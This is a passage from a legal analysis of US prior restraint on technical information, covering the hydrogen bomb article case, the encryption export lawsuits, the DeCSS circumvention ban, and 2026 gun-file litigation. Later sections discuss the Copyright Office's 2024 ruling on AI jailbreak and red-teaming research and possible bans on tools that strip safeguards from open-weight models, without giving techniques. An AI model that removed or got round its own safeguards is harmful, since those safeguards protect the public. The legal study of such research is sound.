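The resulting test is whether the publisher gave concrete help with a crime in order to bring it about. Knowledge of a planned crime can be enough when the speaker is helping the particular person planning it. Knowing only that some unidentified readers will misuse information that others use lawfully is probably not enough, although the Supreme Court has not yet said so in a case about published instructions.

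## Permission before publication: the hydrogen bomb article and the encryption export cases

The families in *Rice* sued after the murders, but a government that fears a publication may try to stop it before it appears. US officials have tried this with technical information in two ways. In 1979 they asked a judge to forbid a magazine article about the hydrogen bomb, and in the 1990s they made people apply for a licence before putting encryption software on the internet. The judge granted the injunction and the licensing system ran for years, but no appeals court upheld either.

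### The hydrogen bomb article

In February 1979 the freelance writer Howard Morland finished an article for *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Madison, Wisconsin, about how a hydrogen bomb works. The article's title was "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It, Why We're Telling It". Morland (2005) calls himself a nuclear weapons abolitionist. He and his editors argued that government secrecy gave Americans a false sense of security, and that everything in the article was already public. The managing editor sent the Department of Energy a copy to check for technical accuracy.

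The department replied that much of the article was secret. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, "restricted data" means all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, unless the government has declassified it. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because it is secret from the moment it is created, even if a private citizen works it out without seeing a government document. The Act forbids anyone to disclose restricted data with reason to believe it will be used to injure the United States or help a foreign nation, and it allows the government to seek an injunction. Officials offered to help rewrite the technical passages. The magazine refused, and the government sued.

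In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), the government argued that public facts can become dangerous once someone selects and combines them. Judge Robert Warren largely agreed. The physicist Hans Bethe had sworn that the public literature did not reveal the design in the manuscript, and Warren found that some of its central concepts were not public. He added that assembling even the published facts took skill, since a reader had to know which ones mattered. The physicist G. I. Taylor had once calculated the power of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine, but few other readers could have done so.

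Warren worried that a medium-sized country might use the article to avoid dead ends and get a hydrogen bomb sooner. He noted that in the late 1930s French physicists had overlooked a seemingly elementary feature of chain reactions, and for about a year nobody else spotted the mistake. He did not think the article was a do-it-yourself guide, because building a hydrogen bomb takes heavy industry and a team of gifted scientists. Only five countries had one, some 26 years after the first American test.

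He then compared the two errors he could make. If he wrongly stopped the article, he would seriously infringe the freedom of the press, but people can repeal a bad law and a court can correct a bad ruling. If he wrongly allowed it, he "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". He also saw no reason why the public needed construction details to debate nuclear policy. He proposed that a panel of weapons scientists and journalists mediate. When that failed, he issued a preliminary injunction that was, as far as he knew, the first of its kind in American history.

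The injunction lasted less than six months. On September 16 the *Madison Press Connection*, a local newspaper, printed a letter that described much of the same design. It came from Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who studied nuclear weapons as a hobby. The government dropped its case the next day, and *The Progressive* published Morland's article that autumn. The order had bound only the magazine, its staff and Morland, so it did not apply to an outsider like Hansen who had reached similar conclusions.

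### How far the ruling reaches

The main obstacle for the government was *New York Times v. United States* (1971), in which the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. The justices gave separate reasons, and lawyers usually take the standard from Justice Potter Stewart, who asked whether publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country or its people. Warren distinguished the case on the grounds that the Pentagon Papers dealt with events at least three years old and that the government had shown little risk beyond embarrassment. He also noted that a federal statute prohibited the disclosure in the hydrogen bomb case.

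The statute is his best point, and his findings on harm fit Stewart's standard less well. He found that the article "could" help some countries build a bomb faster, which is far from certainty, and the damage would have come only after years of industrial work. He compared the harm of wrongly allowing publication with the harm of wrongly forbidding it, and concluded that a modest chance of an enormous harm was enough. That reasoning is sensible for hydrogen bombs, but it is a looser test than Stewart's, and a government could use it against any publication for which an expert can describe a catastrophe.

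The ruling is also weak as precedent. Warren, a trial judge, issued a temporary order about two and a half weeks after the case reached him, relying largely on written statements. The government abandoned the case before an appeals court could decide it. The case shows that a judge may block publication of technical information when a specific statute supports the order and the feared result is the spread of hydrogen bombs. It did not settle whether the "born secret" rule is constitutional. It also left open whether a government may suppress a compilation of purely public facts, because Warren had found that some of Morland's facts were not public.

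The Federation of American Scientists urged both sides to settle and warned Warren that other technologies, such as recombinant DNA, would raise the same problem. The next big dispute was about encryption.

### Encryption as a munition

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. For most of history, governments and armies were its main users, but from the 1970s academics and companies took it up. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, feared it would be unable to read them if good encryption spread abroad. The government therefore put encryption software on its list of munitions, along with tanks, body armour and radar, which meant exporters needed a licence from the State Department.

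In late 1996 President Bill Clinton transferred control of non-military encryption exports to the Commerce Department. Under the department's new rules, anyone who posted encryption software on the internet counted as an exporter unless they took precautions to keep foreigners from downloading it. Software that was already public or came from basic research was exempt from licensing, unless it was encryption software. The rules exempted code printed on paper, although the department reserved the right to control printed code that a scanner could easily read.

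### The same code on paper and on disk

The engineer Philip Karn had already tested the distinction between paper and software. In February 1994 he asked the State Department whether he could export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier that prints source code for several encryption methods. The department said the book was outside its jurisdiction. A week later Karn asked about a disk containing the same code, and the department classed the disk as a munition. He appealed twice within the department, lost both times, and sued.

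Judge Charles Richey ruled against Karn in *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996). Richey assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment covered the code and its comments, which are notes for human readers that the computer ignores. In a footnote he described source code as "merely a means of commanding a computer to perform a function". The government controlled the disk because officials feared that foreign targets would use the software to hide their messages, not because of any idea the code expressed. Richey therefore treated the rule as content-neutral and applied intermediate scrutiny.

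Karn argued that the control achieved nothing, because foreigners could already get the code from the book or the internet, and because the NSA could break some of the methods anyway. Richey refused to consider this argument. He wrote that the President had decided that the spread of encryption harmed the country, and that a court should not second-guess foreign policy. This is the weakest part of the decision, because intermediate scrutiny is supposed to test whether a restriction serves its purpose, and Richey declined to look at the evidence that this one did not.

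Richey had a better answer on the book and the disk. Karn conceded that getting working encryption from printed pages takes more time and effort than getting it from a disk, and Richey thought this justified treating them differently. Karn was not persuaded that it mattered, and he subtitled his own account, *The Applied Cryptography Case*, "Only Americans Can Type!"

In January 1997 an appeals court expressly avoided the constitutional question in *Karn v. United States Department of State* and sent the case back because the Commerce Department had taken over the rules. Two years later a different trial judge, Louis Oberdorfer, ordered a hearing only on whether the disk and the printed code differed materially for someone who wanted a working encryption program. The case ended without a ruling on that, so no court ever measured the difference Richey had relied on.

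### Bernstein and the expressive use of code

As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein noticed that the export rules controlled encryption but not one-way hash functions, which turn data into a fixed-length output that is very hard to reverse. He thought the distinction was absurd because anyone could easily build encryption out of a hash function, and he wrote a program called Snuffle to prove it. He described the method in a paper with equations, in source code that filled fewer than four printed pages, and later in English instructions that restated the code almost line by line. The code could not encrypt anything until someone added a hash function. The State Department told him that he needed a licence to publish any of this. After he sued, it said that the rules covered the code and the English instructions but not the paper.

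Bernstein won before the trial judge, Marilyn Hall Patel, and again in May 1999, by two votes to one, before a panel of the Ninth Circuit. In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), Judge Betty Fletcher asked whether the government could make Bernstein seek permission under these particular rules, not whether it could ever restrict Snuffle.

Fletcher started with *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer Publishing Co.* (1988), in which the Supreme Court struck down an Ohio city's system that let the mayor refuse permits for newspaper vending boxes whenever he thought a permit was not in the public interest. People who need an official's permission to speak tend to censor themselves, so they may challenge a system of unlimited discretion without waiting for a refusal. Fletcher thought the encryption rules gave officials just as much discretion, since they could refuse a licence whenever an export seemed inconsistent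 with "U.S. national security and foreign policy interests". She quoted a 1996 report in which software companies said they had good reason not to voice their complaints because they were at the regulators' mercy.

This rule protects only people whose licences are closely connected to expression, so a builder who needs a permit cannot use it. Fletcher therefore had to decide whether source code is expressive. Cryptographers testified that they use it to explain their methods precisely to each other, much as mathematicians use equations, and the government offered no contrary evidence. It argued instead that source code differs from a recipe or a manual because it can control a computer without conveying anything to the user.

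Fletcher gave two answers. The first was that a computer cannot run source code until another program, a compiler, translates it into object code. This distinction is thin, because compiling may take only a few keystrokes. The second was that otherwise protected expression does not lose its protection because it has some functional use. She wrote that computers would soon respond to spoken commands, and that this should not give the government the power to license speech. Her second argument is stronger now that people direct computers in ordinary English.

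She stressed that the holding was narrow. She wrote that much software is not expressive, and she gave no opinion on object code because nobody had presented evidence about its expressive uses in cryptography. She also left open whether the rules were content-based. She considered the English instructions more clearly protected than the code, placing them "nearer the heartland of the First Amendment." The government had not argued that Snuffle posed the kind of direct and immediate danger that Warren found in Morland's article.

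Judge Thomas Nelson dissented, writing that most people who obtain encryption code want to encrypt something, not read the code, so exporting it is usually more like supplying a tool than making a statement. He accepted that Bernstein, as an academic, might have a good claim about his own publication, but thought he had no right to challenge the rules as a whole. The judges disagreed mainly about whether to focus on the experts who exchange code, as Fletcher did, or on everyone who runs it, as Nelson did. A file that a hundred researchers study and a million people run could support either view.

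Fletcher's opinion stood for less than five months. On September 30, 1999, the Ninth Circuit withdrew it and agreed to rehear *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999) before a larger group of its judges, who never decided the case. A withdrawn opinion binds no court, even in the Ninth Circuit, though judges elsewhere may still find its reasoning persuasive.

### The safeguards a licensing scheme needs

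The Bernstein panel's other objection was to the procedure for getting a licence. Here the law is more secure, because it comes from the Supreme Court. Ronald Freedman, who ran a cinema in Baltimore, showed a film without first submitting it to Maryland's board of censors. The state admitted that the board would have approved the film, but convicted him anyway. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Court reversed the conviction because the censorship system lacked three safeguards:

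1. The censor may hold up the speech only for a short, fixed period.
2. A court must be able to review the decision promptly.
3. The censor must go to court to suppress the speech, and must prove that suppression is justified.

The Court reasoned that a censor may care less about free speech than a judge would, because the censor's job is to censor. A speaker who must wait and then pay for a lawsuit may also give up, so delay helps the censor.

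The encryption rules failed the first two requirements. Officials had 90 days to decide an application or pass it to the President, but the President had no deadline, so an applicant could wait indefinitely. An applicant who lost could appeal within the Commerce Department, which promised only to decide "within a reasonable time". The rules barred court review.

Later cases have limited *Freedman*. In *FW/PBS v. City of Dallas* (1990), which concerned licences for sex-related businesses, three justices thought that the government need not always go to court first, because a business refused a licence has a strong reason to sue. *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002) matters more for software. The Supreme Court held that a city could run a content-neutral permit system for large park events without the *Freedman* safeguards, provided its standards were clear enough to guide officials and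 let a court review their decisions.

*Thomas* undercuts part of Fletcher's reasoning, because she thought the same procedural requirements applied whether or not a licensing rule was aimed at content. If a court today followed Richey and treated the licensing of code as regulation of what the code does, the government might need only clear standards and effective court review. The encryption rules of the 1990s would probably have failed even this easier test.

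### Junger and the change of rules

Peter Junger, a law professor at Case Western Reserve University in Ohio, wanted to post encryption source code on the website for his course on computers and the law, to show students how computers work. In 1997 the Commerce Department told him that four of his five programs fell under the export rules. It also said he could export a printed chapter of his textbook that contained encryption code, but might need a licence for the same chapter in electronic form. He sued without applying for a licence. The trial judge, James Gwin, ruled that encryption source code was too functional for the First Amendment to protect it.

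The Sixth Circuit reversed that ruling in *Junger v. Daley* (2000). Chief Judge Boyce Martin compared source code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but which musicians use to communicate. He held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange information and ideas. He wrote that courts should take the code's function into account later, when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it.

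For that stage, Martin pointed to intermediate scrutiny. He quoted an earlier Supreme Court decision requiring the government to show that the harms it fears are "real, not merely conjectural" and that the regulation will actually reduce them. Under that test, a judge could hardly have dismissed Karn's argument that the code was already available abroad. But Martin did not apply it. The Commerce Department had changed the rules after oral argument, so he sent the case back for the trial court to decide whether Junger could still challenge them.

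The new rules took effect on January 14, 2000. People could post publicly available encryption source code without a licence, although they generally had to send the government a copy or tell it where to find the code. Karn agreed to let his case end, and wrote that "for all practical purposes I got everything I wanted". Junger's case produced no further ruling on the constitutional question.

Bernstein continued his lawsuit because he objected to the remaining restrictions. In October 2002, according to a press release circulated by McCullagh (2002) as *DOJ says Bernstein encryption case is moot, should be dismissed*, the government told the court that it would not enforce several parts of the rules. Patel dismissed the case the following year. *The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed* (2003) quotes her as saying that Bernstein could return to court if he faced "a concrete threat of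 enforcement". A comment in LinuxSecurity's *Impact of Bernstein Cryptography Case Dismissal on Software Rights* complained that whenever somebody challenged a restriction on publishing software, the government's policy was to promise not to enforce it as written, which ended the case and left the rule intact.

The Supreme Court never heard any of the three cases. The Commerce Department gave the researchers most of the freedom they wanted by changing its rules, but it could in principle change them again.

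### Whether the cases settled that "code is speech"

Many people remember these disputes as settling that "code is speech". In 2026 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, wrote that its challenge to the encryption controls helped establish that principle, which it used to criticise new export controls on AI models.

EFF is right that the cases moved the law in this direction, but the slogan overstates how far. *Junger* holds that the First Amendment covers source code, and it binds federal courts in Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee. That coverage does not guarantee that a programmer will win. Karn lost even though the judge assumed that the First Amendment covered his disk, and the opinion in Bernstein's favour no longer has legal force. No court in these cases held that object code is speech. In 2026 the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey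 and Delaware, considered both *Bernstein* and *Junger* in a dispute over 3D-printed gun files.

EFF also argues, relying less on the slogan, that export controls are easy to abuse, especially when officials impose them without clear and fair standards. The Supreme Court's decision in *Lakewood* supports that objection wherever a licence is closely connected to expression. A court can accept the objection without deciding how much protection code deserves.

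### Proposals to classify or license AI research

Some people who fear catastrophe from AI want to bring back permission before publication. Alex Mark works at the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative and Aaron Scher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which both work on risks from advanced AI. Their paper *Governing AI R&D* (2025) examines two versions for the United States. Under research classification, the government would make certain AI findings secret, as it does with nuclear weapons data. Under approval regulation, a developer would need permission to train a powerful model, release its weights or let customers use it.

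They take the Atomic Energy Act as a model for classification because it applies to private and academic researchers as well as government staff. As an example of what scientific secrecy can achieve, they cite physicists in the United States who in 1940 withheld a finding that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists made a faulty measurement, decided that graphite was unsuitable, and turned to heavy water, which they never obtained in sufficient quantity. Warren had this sort of blind alley in mind. However, the physicists kept the secret voluntarily, at a time when few people anywhere could repeat the work.

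Mark and Scher accept that an order enforcing classification would be a prior restraint and would have to meet Stewart's standard. They wrote in September 2025 that AI had not yet caused destruction comparable to a nuclear explosion, so the government could probably defend a restraint only where it had hard evidence of danger. They also conclude that no agency has the power to classify AI research. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required clear authority from Congress before an agency decides a question of great economic or political importance, so Congress would have to pass a new law.

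The nuclear comparison has a practical weakness, which they recognise. A country that learns how a hydrogen bomb works still needs rare materials and a large industry, whereas someone who learns a new AI method may be able to use it on an ordinary computer. They conclude that AI secrecy would need a strong classification system. Secrecy would achieve more for AI because knowledge is a larger share of what a person needs. But it would also be much harder to maintain, because many more people could discover such knowledge independently, as Hansen did, and use it at once.

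A broad definition of secret research could also stifle public debate. Mark and Scher quote Morland's complaint that the nuclear law restricts discussion of how a government might use its weapons as well as how it makes them, even though the nation's survival depends on the policy for using them. A law that classified all research on dangerous AI could similarly stop outsiders from checking safety claims made by companies or agencies.

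They are more hopeful about approval regulation, which they think courts would accept if it had clear standards, quick decisions and judicial review, and if the government had to justify each refusal. They argue that even under strict scrutiny, the government could rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*, in which the Supreme Court accepted a national security interest without proof of an imminent attack. This stretches *Holder*, since a developer who releases a model to the public is not coordinating with a terrorist group.

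They also argue that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss, but not weights. They compare weights to object code because nobody discusses trillions of parameters one by one, and a machine rather than a person uses them. The argument is plausible but has less support in precedent than they suggest. They say that the Ninth Circuit refused to treat object code as speech, but the panel expressly gave no opinion on that question, and the court later withdrew the decision.

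Speed is another difficulty. Mark and Scher estimate that a federal agency may need up to 90 days for White House review of a draft rule, one to six months for public comment, and up to 90 more days for a final review. They want Congress to exempt an AI regulator from much of this process because models change faster than the rules could. But courts tolerate licensing only when applicants and judges can know the standard in advance. A regulator that rewrites its standard every few months, with little public explanation, starts to resemble the officials in *Lakewood* and *Bernstein*.

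The US government can probably block a particular publication on national security grounds only by showing that it would cause direct, immediate and irreparable harm. The only judge to find that a technical article met this test acted under a statute specifically about nuclear weapons. If the government requires licences for expression, it must set definite standards and allow prompt court review. If the rule targets content, the government must also decide quickly and usually bears the burden of justifying a refusal. Instructions in English are clearly expression, and so is source code, at least in the Sixth Circuit, but these cases don't settle whether object code or model weights are.

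## The DVD-unlocking program and bans on circumvention tools

*Junger* left open how much protection source code keeps once a court considers what the code does. The Second Circuit, which covers New York, Connecticut and Vermont, answered a year later in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001). It upheld an order that stopped a hacker magazine from posting a program for unlocking DVDs. The ruling is the closest US analogue to a ban on tools that remove a model's safeguards, because Congress had outlawed supplying DVD-unlocking programs as well as using them.

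### DeCSS and the studios' lawsuit

Film studios began releasing DVDs in 1997 and encrypted them with the Content Scramble System, or CSS. Licensed players used secret keys to decrypt a film for viewing but did not let the viewer copy it. In September 1999 Jon Johansen, a Norwegian teenager, worked with two people he had met online to extract the keys from a licensed player. He then wrote DeCSS, a program that decrypted a DVD and saved the film as an ordinary file. He was apparently trying to build a player for the Linux operating system, which had no licensed one.

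In November 1999 Eric Corley, the publisher of *2600: The Hacker Quarterly*, posted an article on the magazine's website about the cracking of CSS and attached DeCSS as both source code and object code. He testified that leaving out the code would have been like "printing a story about a picture and not printing the picture". Hundreds of other sites posted the program too. Eight studios sued in January 2000. After Judge Lewis Kaplan ordered him to take DeCSS down, Corley kept linking to other sites that had it and called this "electronic civil disobedience". After a trial, Kaplan barred him from posting the program or linking to it.

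### What the statute forbids

The studios relied on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998. Section 1201 of the U.S. Code's *Title 17* forbids people to circumvent a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. It separately forbids them to "traffic" in tools for doing this, which includes giving the tools away. A tool is illegal if it meets any one of three tests:

1. Someone designed or produced it primarily for circumvention.
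2. It has only limited commercially significant purpose or use apart from circumvention.
3. The supplier markets it for circumvention, or knows that a partner does.

None of the tests requires proof that the supplier wanted anyone to infringe copyright, so the statute reaches much further than *Rice*. Kaplan thought it irrelevant that Johansen may have wanted a Linux player. He also rejected the argument that CSS did not "effectively" control access because a teenager had broken it. Under the statute, even a weak measure is effective if people ordinarily need to apply some information, process or treatment, with the copyright owner's authority, to get access to the work.

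### Three audiences for code

Judge Jon Newman, who wrote the appeal opinion, had to reconcile his treatment of DeCSS with a ruling his court had made a year earlier. In *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Vartuli* (2000), the defendants sold a program called Recurrence that gave signals to buy and sell currency futures. They advertised that customers should follow the signals "with no second-guessing". The government said the defendants had to register as trading advisers, and they replied that the signals were protected speech. The court disagreed, because a customer who used Recurrence as advertised would follow its signals without thinking about them.

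Newman explained that *Vartuli* had dealt with two audiences, the computer and the program's user. What a programmer communicates to the computer is never protected speech, but what they communicate to the user may be, depending on whether the user considers the message or simply obeys it. The *Vartuli* court had not considered a third audience, programmers who read code to learn from each other, and because of them Newman held that the First Amendment covered DeCSS. His holding included the object code, a question the *Bernstein* panel had left open, because experienced programmers can read it. He wrote that a novel written in ones and zeros would be no less speech than one in Sanskrit. The Third Circuit has since taken a stricter approach in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (Krause, 2026), which held that courts cannot assume coverage and that whoever claims it must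 show an expressive use.

First Amendment coverage did little to help Corley. His supporters argued that code is like a cake recipe because it does nothing until somebody runs it. Newman replied that a cook has to understand a recipe and decide to follow it, whereas a person who understands nothing about DeCSS can unlock a film with a click. He therefore treated the program as having both speech and functional elements. The DMCA applied to DeCSS because of what it made a computer do, regardless of what it might teach a reader, so the ban was content-neutral and faced intermediate scrutiny. Newman compared it to a ban on skeleton keys for jail cells, which would still be content-neutral if some of the keys had slogans on them.

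This reasoning relied partly on older cases that looked to the government's purpose. *Reed* later held that a law that singles out content on its face is subject to strict scrutiny even if its purpose is innocent. Still, Newman's distinction has survived so far. In *Green v. Department of Justice* (2022), the federal appeals court in Washington also applied intermediate scrutiny to section 1201, reasoning that it targets circumvention and the tools for it.

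### Why the ban survived

The government had a substantial interest in protecting encrypted films, and Newman thought that interest had nothing to do with suppressing ideas. The harder question was whether the ban burdened substantially more speech than necessary, since Congress could have punished only the people who unlocked films without permission. Newman answered that a content-neutral law need not be the least restrictive one available, and that Corley had suggested no other way to stop a program from spreading instantly around the world. Kaplan had pointed out that a book pirate once needed a printing press, which a publisher could find and shut down. Everyone who receives DeCSS, however, can copy films and pass on perfect copies of the program.

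The court had no good answer to the fact that DeCSS was already widely available. Kaplan admitted this, and had only indirect evidence that the program had increased piracy, such as a rise in advertisements for pirated DVDs. He hoped that his order would deter others. The court in *Junger* had called for proof that a restriction would reduce the harm, and it is hard to see how removing one copy out of hundreds did so. A California appeals court reached a different result under trade secret law in *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner* (2004). It threw out an order against posting DeCSS because so many people had published the program that it was no longer secret.

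Kaplan treated links more cautiously than the program. If website owners were liable for every link that led to DeCSS, they would stop linking, and readers would lose the lawful material on the same pages. He therefore required clear and convincing evidence that the person responsible for a link knew that the program was on the linked site, knew that offering it was illegal, and kept the link up to spread it. Corley met all three conditions. The Second Circuit upheld the order without deciding whether the First Amendment requires such a strict test, but it rejected Corley's argument that the studios also had to prove an intent to cause harm.

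### Edward Felten's paper

In 2000 a music-industry group invited the public to try to defeat its new methods of protecting digital songs. Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, and several colleagues succeeded and wrote a paper explaining how. An industry lawyer warned them that presenting it could expose them to a DMCA lawsuit, and in April 2001 they withdrew it from a conference. They then sued for a ruling that they could publish. The industry said it had never meant to take them to court. They presented the paper that August, and a judge dismissed their case. The Congressional Research Service's *Anticircumvention under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act* notes that the dispute produced no definitive interpretation of the Act.

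The threat was legally weak. Section 1201 bans trafficking in a "technology, product, service, device, component, or part thereof", and a scientific paper is not obviously any of these. More importantly, the argument used to uphold the DeCSS ban does not extend to prose, because a paper cannot decrypt anything. As Volokh argued about algorithms described in ordinary language, a law that forbids the description restricts speech and would normally face strict scrutiny. Newman noted that when courts had denied protection to instructions, they did so because the instructions told people how to commit crimes. None had held that instructions as such fall outside the First Amendment.

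The authorities have been more willing to act against working programs than against publications. In 2001 prosecutors charged Dmitry Sklyarov, a Russian programmer, over software that unlocked electronic books, although a jury later acquitted his employer. In *Green*, by contrast, the government conceded that the DMCA would not stop Matthew Green, a computer scientist, from publishing an academic book on security research that included example code for bypassing protections.

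Newman saw that this line between code and prose might not last. Experimental programs could already turn an English description into source code, and he expected computers to become increasingly able to carry out instructions written for people. AI coding agents now do this routinely. In a footnote, he wrote that such prose is "clearly protected". But he had justified giving code less protection by saying that it works without human understanding, and a prose guide pasted into a coding agent works in much the same way. A government lawyer could use his reasoning to argue against his footnote. The best reply is that most people still use a guide by reading it, and a ban would burden them all.

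### The research exemptions and the 2024 request

The DMCA's permanent exemptions for research are narrow. A researcher may break the encryption on a lawfully obtained copy of a work if the research requires it, but must first make a good-faith effort to get permission. Courts must consider the researcher's training and whether the researcher released the results in a way that advanced knowledge or helped infringers. The researcher may share tools with collaborators or with someone checking the work, but the exemption does not mention sharing them with the public. Security testers need actual permission from the owner or operator of the computer.

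Every three years the Librarian of Congress, advised by the Copyright Office, can add temporary exemptions for people who use particular kinds of work. Under the U.S. Code, these exemptions cover only the act of circumvention and give no defence to someone who distributes a tool, so a researcher can be allowed to use a program that nobody may lawfully supply.

In 2023 Jonathan Weiss petitioned for an exemption to study bias in generative AI. The Hacking Policy Council, which represents security interests, and a group of academics asked for a broader one. The council's *Ex Parte Meeting Concerning Class 4* (2024) describes their proposal as covering good-faith research on whether AI is trustworthy, beyond security and safety. The Justice Department's computer crime section wrote to stress the value of such research.

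The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) called the research valuable and probably lawful under copyright, but recommended refusing the exemption. It found that researchers mainly feared losing their accounts, which AI companies can close regardless of copyright law. It also doubted that the research violated section 1201, because safeguards let through an almost infinite variety of prompts and don't require users to supply anything like a password to get an answer. The system processes a jailbreak like any other prompt. The researchers had also mentioned fine-tuning, but the office thought a model's safety training was unlikely to count as an effective access control, partly because harmless fine-tuning can weaken it by accident.

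The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises on these exemptions, disagreed on one point. It argued that a researcher who uses a jailbreak to extract hidden instructions that a model is trained not to reveal does circumvent a protection. The U.S. Copyright Office was not persuaded, and worried that granting an exemption would imply that similar research was illegal without one.

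The Librarian adopted the recommendation in a rule that took effect on October 28, 2024. Suzy Wilson of the Copyright Office said the refusal was no comment on the merits of the research, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024). In *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy welcomed the finding that common research techniques do not violate the Act. Supporters of the request are right to value this finding, but the office had a thin record that dealt almost entirely with closed services, and a judge could disagree with it. The office suggested that Congress might act, and invited researchers to bring better evidence to the next round. The rule runs until October 2027.

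### Safeguards that protect the public

Someone who has downloaded an open-weight model already has access to the whole work, and the model's safeguards control only how it responds. If the Copyright Office is right, Congress would need a new statute to ban tools that remove those safeguards. Such a law would serve a more important interest than the DMCA does. In his trial ruling, excerpted in Open Casebook's *Class 7*, Kaplan used a virus that disables systems the country depends on as his example of code that government must be able to regulate.

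A ban on these tools would still be harder to defend for two reasons. First, DeCSS produced the copyable film the studios feared, and Kaplan justified the easier test partly by how little stood between posting DeCSS and that harm. A person who strips a model's safeguards must still ask the model for help and usually act on the answer. Second, a model's safeguards block certain answers because of what they say, while CSS locked every film regardless of its content, so a court might see a law protecting those safeguards as aimed at content and apply strict scrutiny. The government would do better to define the banned tools by what the altered model can do by itself, such as breaking into computers.

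The developer's licence could also defeat a claim under the existing Act. Circumvention means bypassing a measure "without the authority of the copyright owner", and the Second Circuit noted that people may supply a tool if the owner of the protected material has authorised the circumvention. Many developers of open-weight models license anyone to modify them. That permission may have limits, since the court also held that permission to watch a DVD is not permission to decrypt it. Meta's terms for Llama 3.2, for example, forbid users to remove the model's safety measures. A user who broke those terms could be sued for breach of contract, but the breach would not make safety training an access control. Under a public-safety statute, by contrast, Congress could ban a tool even if the developer allowed it, because a developer cannot consent on behalf of the people an altered model might harm.

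Under *Corley*, the government can ban a tool because of what it makes a computer do, without proving that the supplier wanted anyone to break the law. Such a ban faces intermediate scrutiny, while a ban on explaining the same technique in prose would normally face strict scrutiny. Section 1201 applies only to measures that control access to copyrighted works, and a model's safeguards probably do not qualify.

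## 3D-printed gun files and whether code is speech

The Second Circuit ruled against Eric Corley over DeCSS only after accepting that the First Amendment covered the program and testing the ban against it. On February 12, 2026, the Third Circuit held in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* that a publisher of computer code may lose at the first step, on whether the First Amendment covers the code at all. The three-judge panel unanimously upheld the dismissal of a challenge to a state law on files for 3D-printing guns because the publisher had not explained what its files expressed. Lawyers make many of the same arguments about the weights of AI models.

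### The files and the New Jersey law

Defense Distributed is a Texas company that promotes gun rights and publishes what it calls "digital firearms information". Its best-known files are for the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol that has no serial number and that police cannot trace. Judge Krause, who wrote the opinion, described several kinds of files. Computer-aided design (CAD) files are models that a person can study and alter on a screen but cannot feed straight into a printer. Computer-aided manufacturing (CAM) files are, according to the company's complaint, "ready for insertion" into a printer. The collection also includes text and PDF documents, such as notes on assembling guns and on federal gun laws.

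In July 2018 New Jersey's attorney general threatened to sue unless the company stopped publishing printable-gun files for people in the state. The company took the files off its website and for a few months mailed them to customers on USB drives and memory cards. That November the state made it a crime to distribute certain "digital instructions" to anyone in New Jersey who is not a registered or licensed gun manufacturer. The ban covers CAD files and other electronic code or instructions in the form of digital models, but only if they "may be used to program a three-dimensional printer" to make a gun or a gun part.

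The definition of "distribute" is very broad. *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (Blackman and Flores, 2026), written by the company's lawyers, points out that the term covers displaying, advertising and sharing a file, even for free. The text does not require prosecutors to prove that the distributor wanted anyone to print a gun, so the offence resembles the DVD-tool ban more than the purpose limb of the bomb-making statute. The company has published online again since 2020, but it screens visitors and turns away people in New Jersey who have no federal firearms licence.

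The company and the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group whose members want to receive and share the files, first sued in Texas in 2018. Courts then disagreed for years about where the case belonged. The Fifth Circuit decided that the case should never have been transferred to New Jersey and had a Texas judge ask for it back, but the New Jersey court refused. In 2023 the New Jersey trial judge, Michael Shipp, dismissed the complaint, listed the further facts he needed, and allowed the company to add them. The company appealed instead, arguing that all computer code is protected speech.

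### The meaning of "may be used"

The company also argued that the statute was too vague to obey, because a file that one programmer can use may be useless to another. Krause disagreed, reading the law to cover only files within a narrow class that can program a printer to make a gun. A file either can do this or cannot, and juries routinely decide technical questions of that sort. In close cases, the requirement of proof beyond a reasonable doubt protects the defendant. A text file about federal gun law falls outside the statute because nobody can program a printer with it.

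This part of the ruling would help a legislature write a clear ban on a technical file, which could name a type of file and a function that experts can check. But a clear ban can still restrict a great deal of harmless sharing. Krause wrote that a file's other uses make no difference, so a teacher who gives a working model to an unlicensed student in New Jersey for a design lesson appears to commit the same offence as someone arming a gang.

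### When the First Amendment covers code

Krause agreed with other appeals courts that the First Amendment can cover code. But she held that a court cannot assume it does, because code is inherently functional. The person challenging a law must show that the particular use of code the law burdens involves communicating ideas. "Purely functional code with no expressive purpose, use, or intent" falls outside the amendment.

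She rejected the Sixth Circuit's comparison, in *Junger*, of code to a musical score. She wrote that playing music is always expressive, but running code often is not. Her point holds even if a machine plays the score, because the result is still music, whereas running a CAM file produces part of a gun.

Krause also borrowed an argument from the law professor Orin Kerr, who had criticised *Junger* soon after the decision. Kerr argued that robbing a bank is the most instructive way to teach someone how to do it, but that this does not make robbery speech. If code were speech merely because a reader could learn from it, every object and act would be speech too. Krause added that laws against distributing viruses or ransomware do not automatically violate the programmer's freedom of expression.

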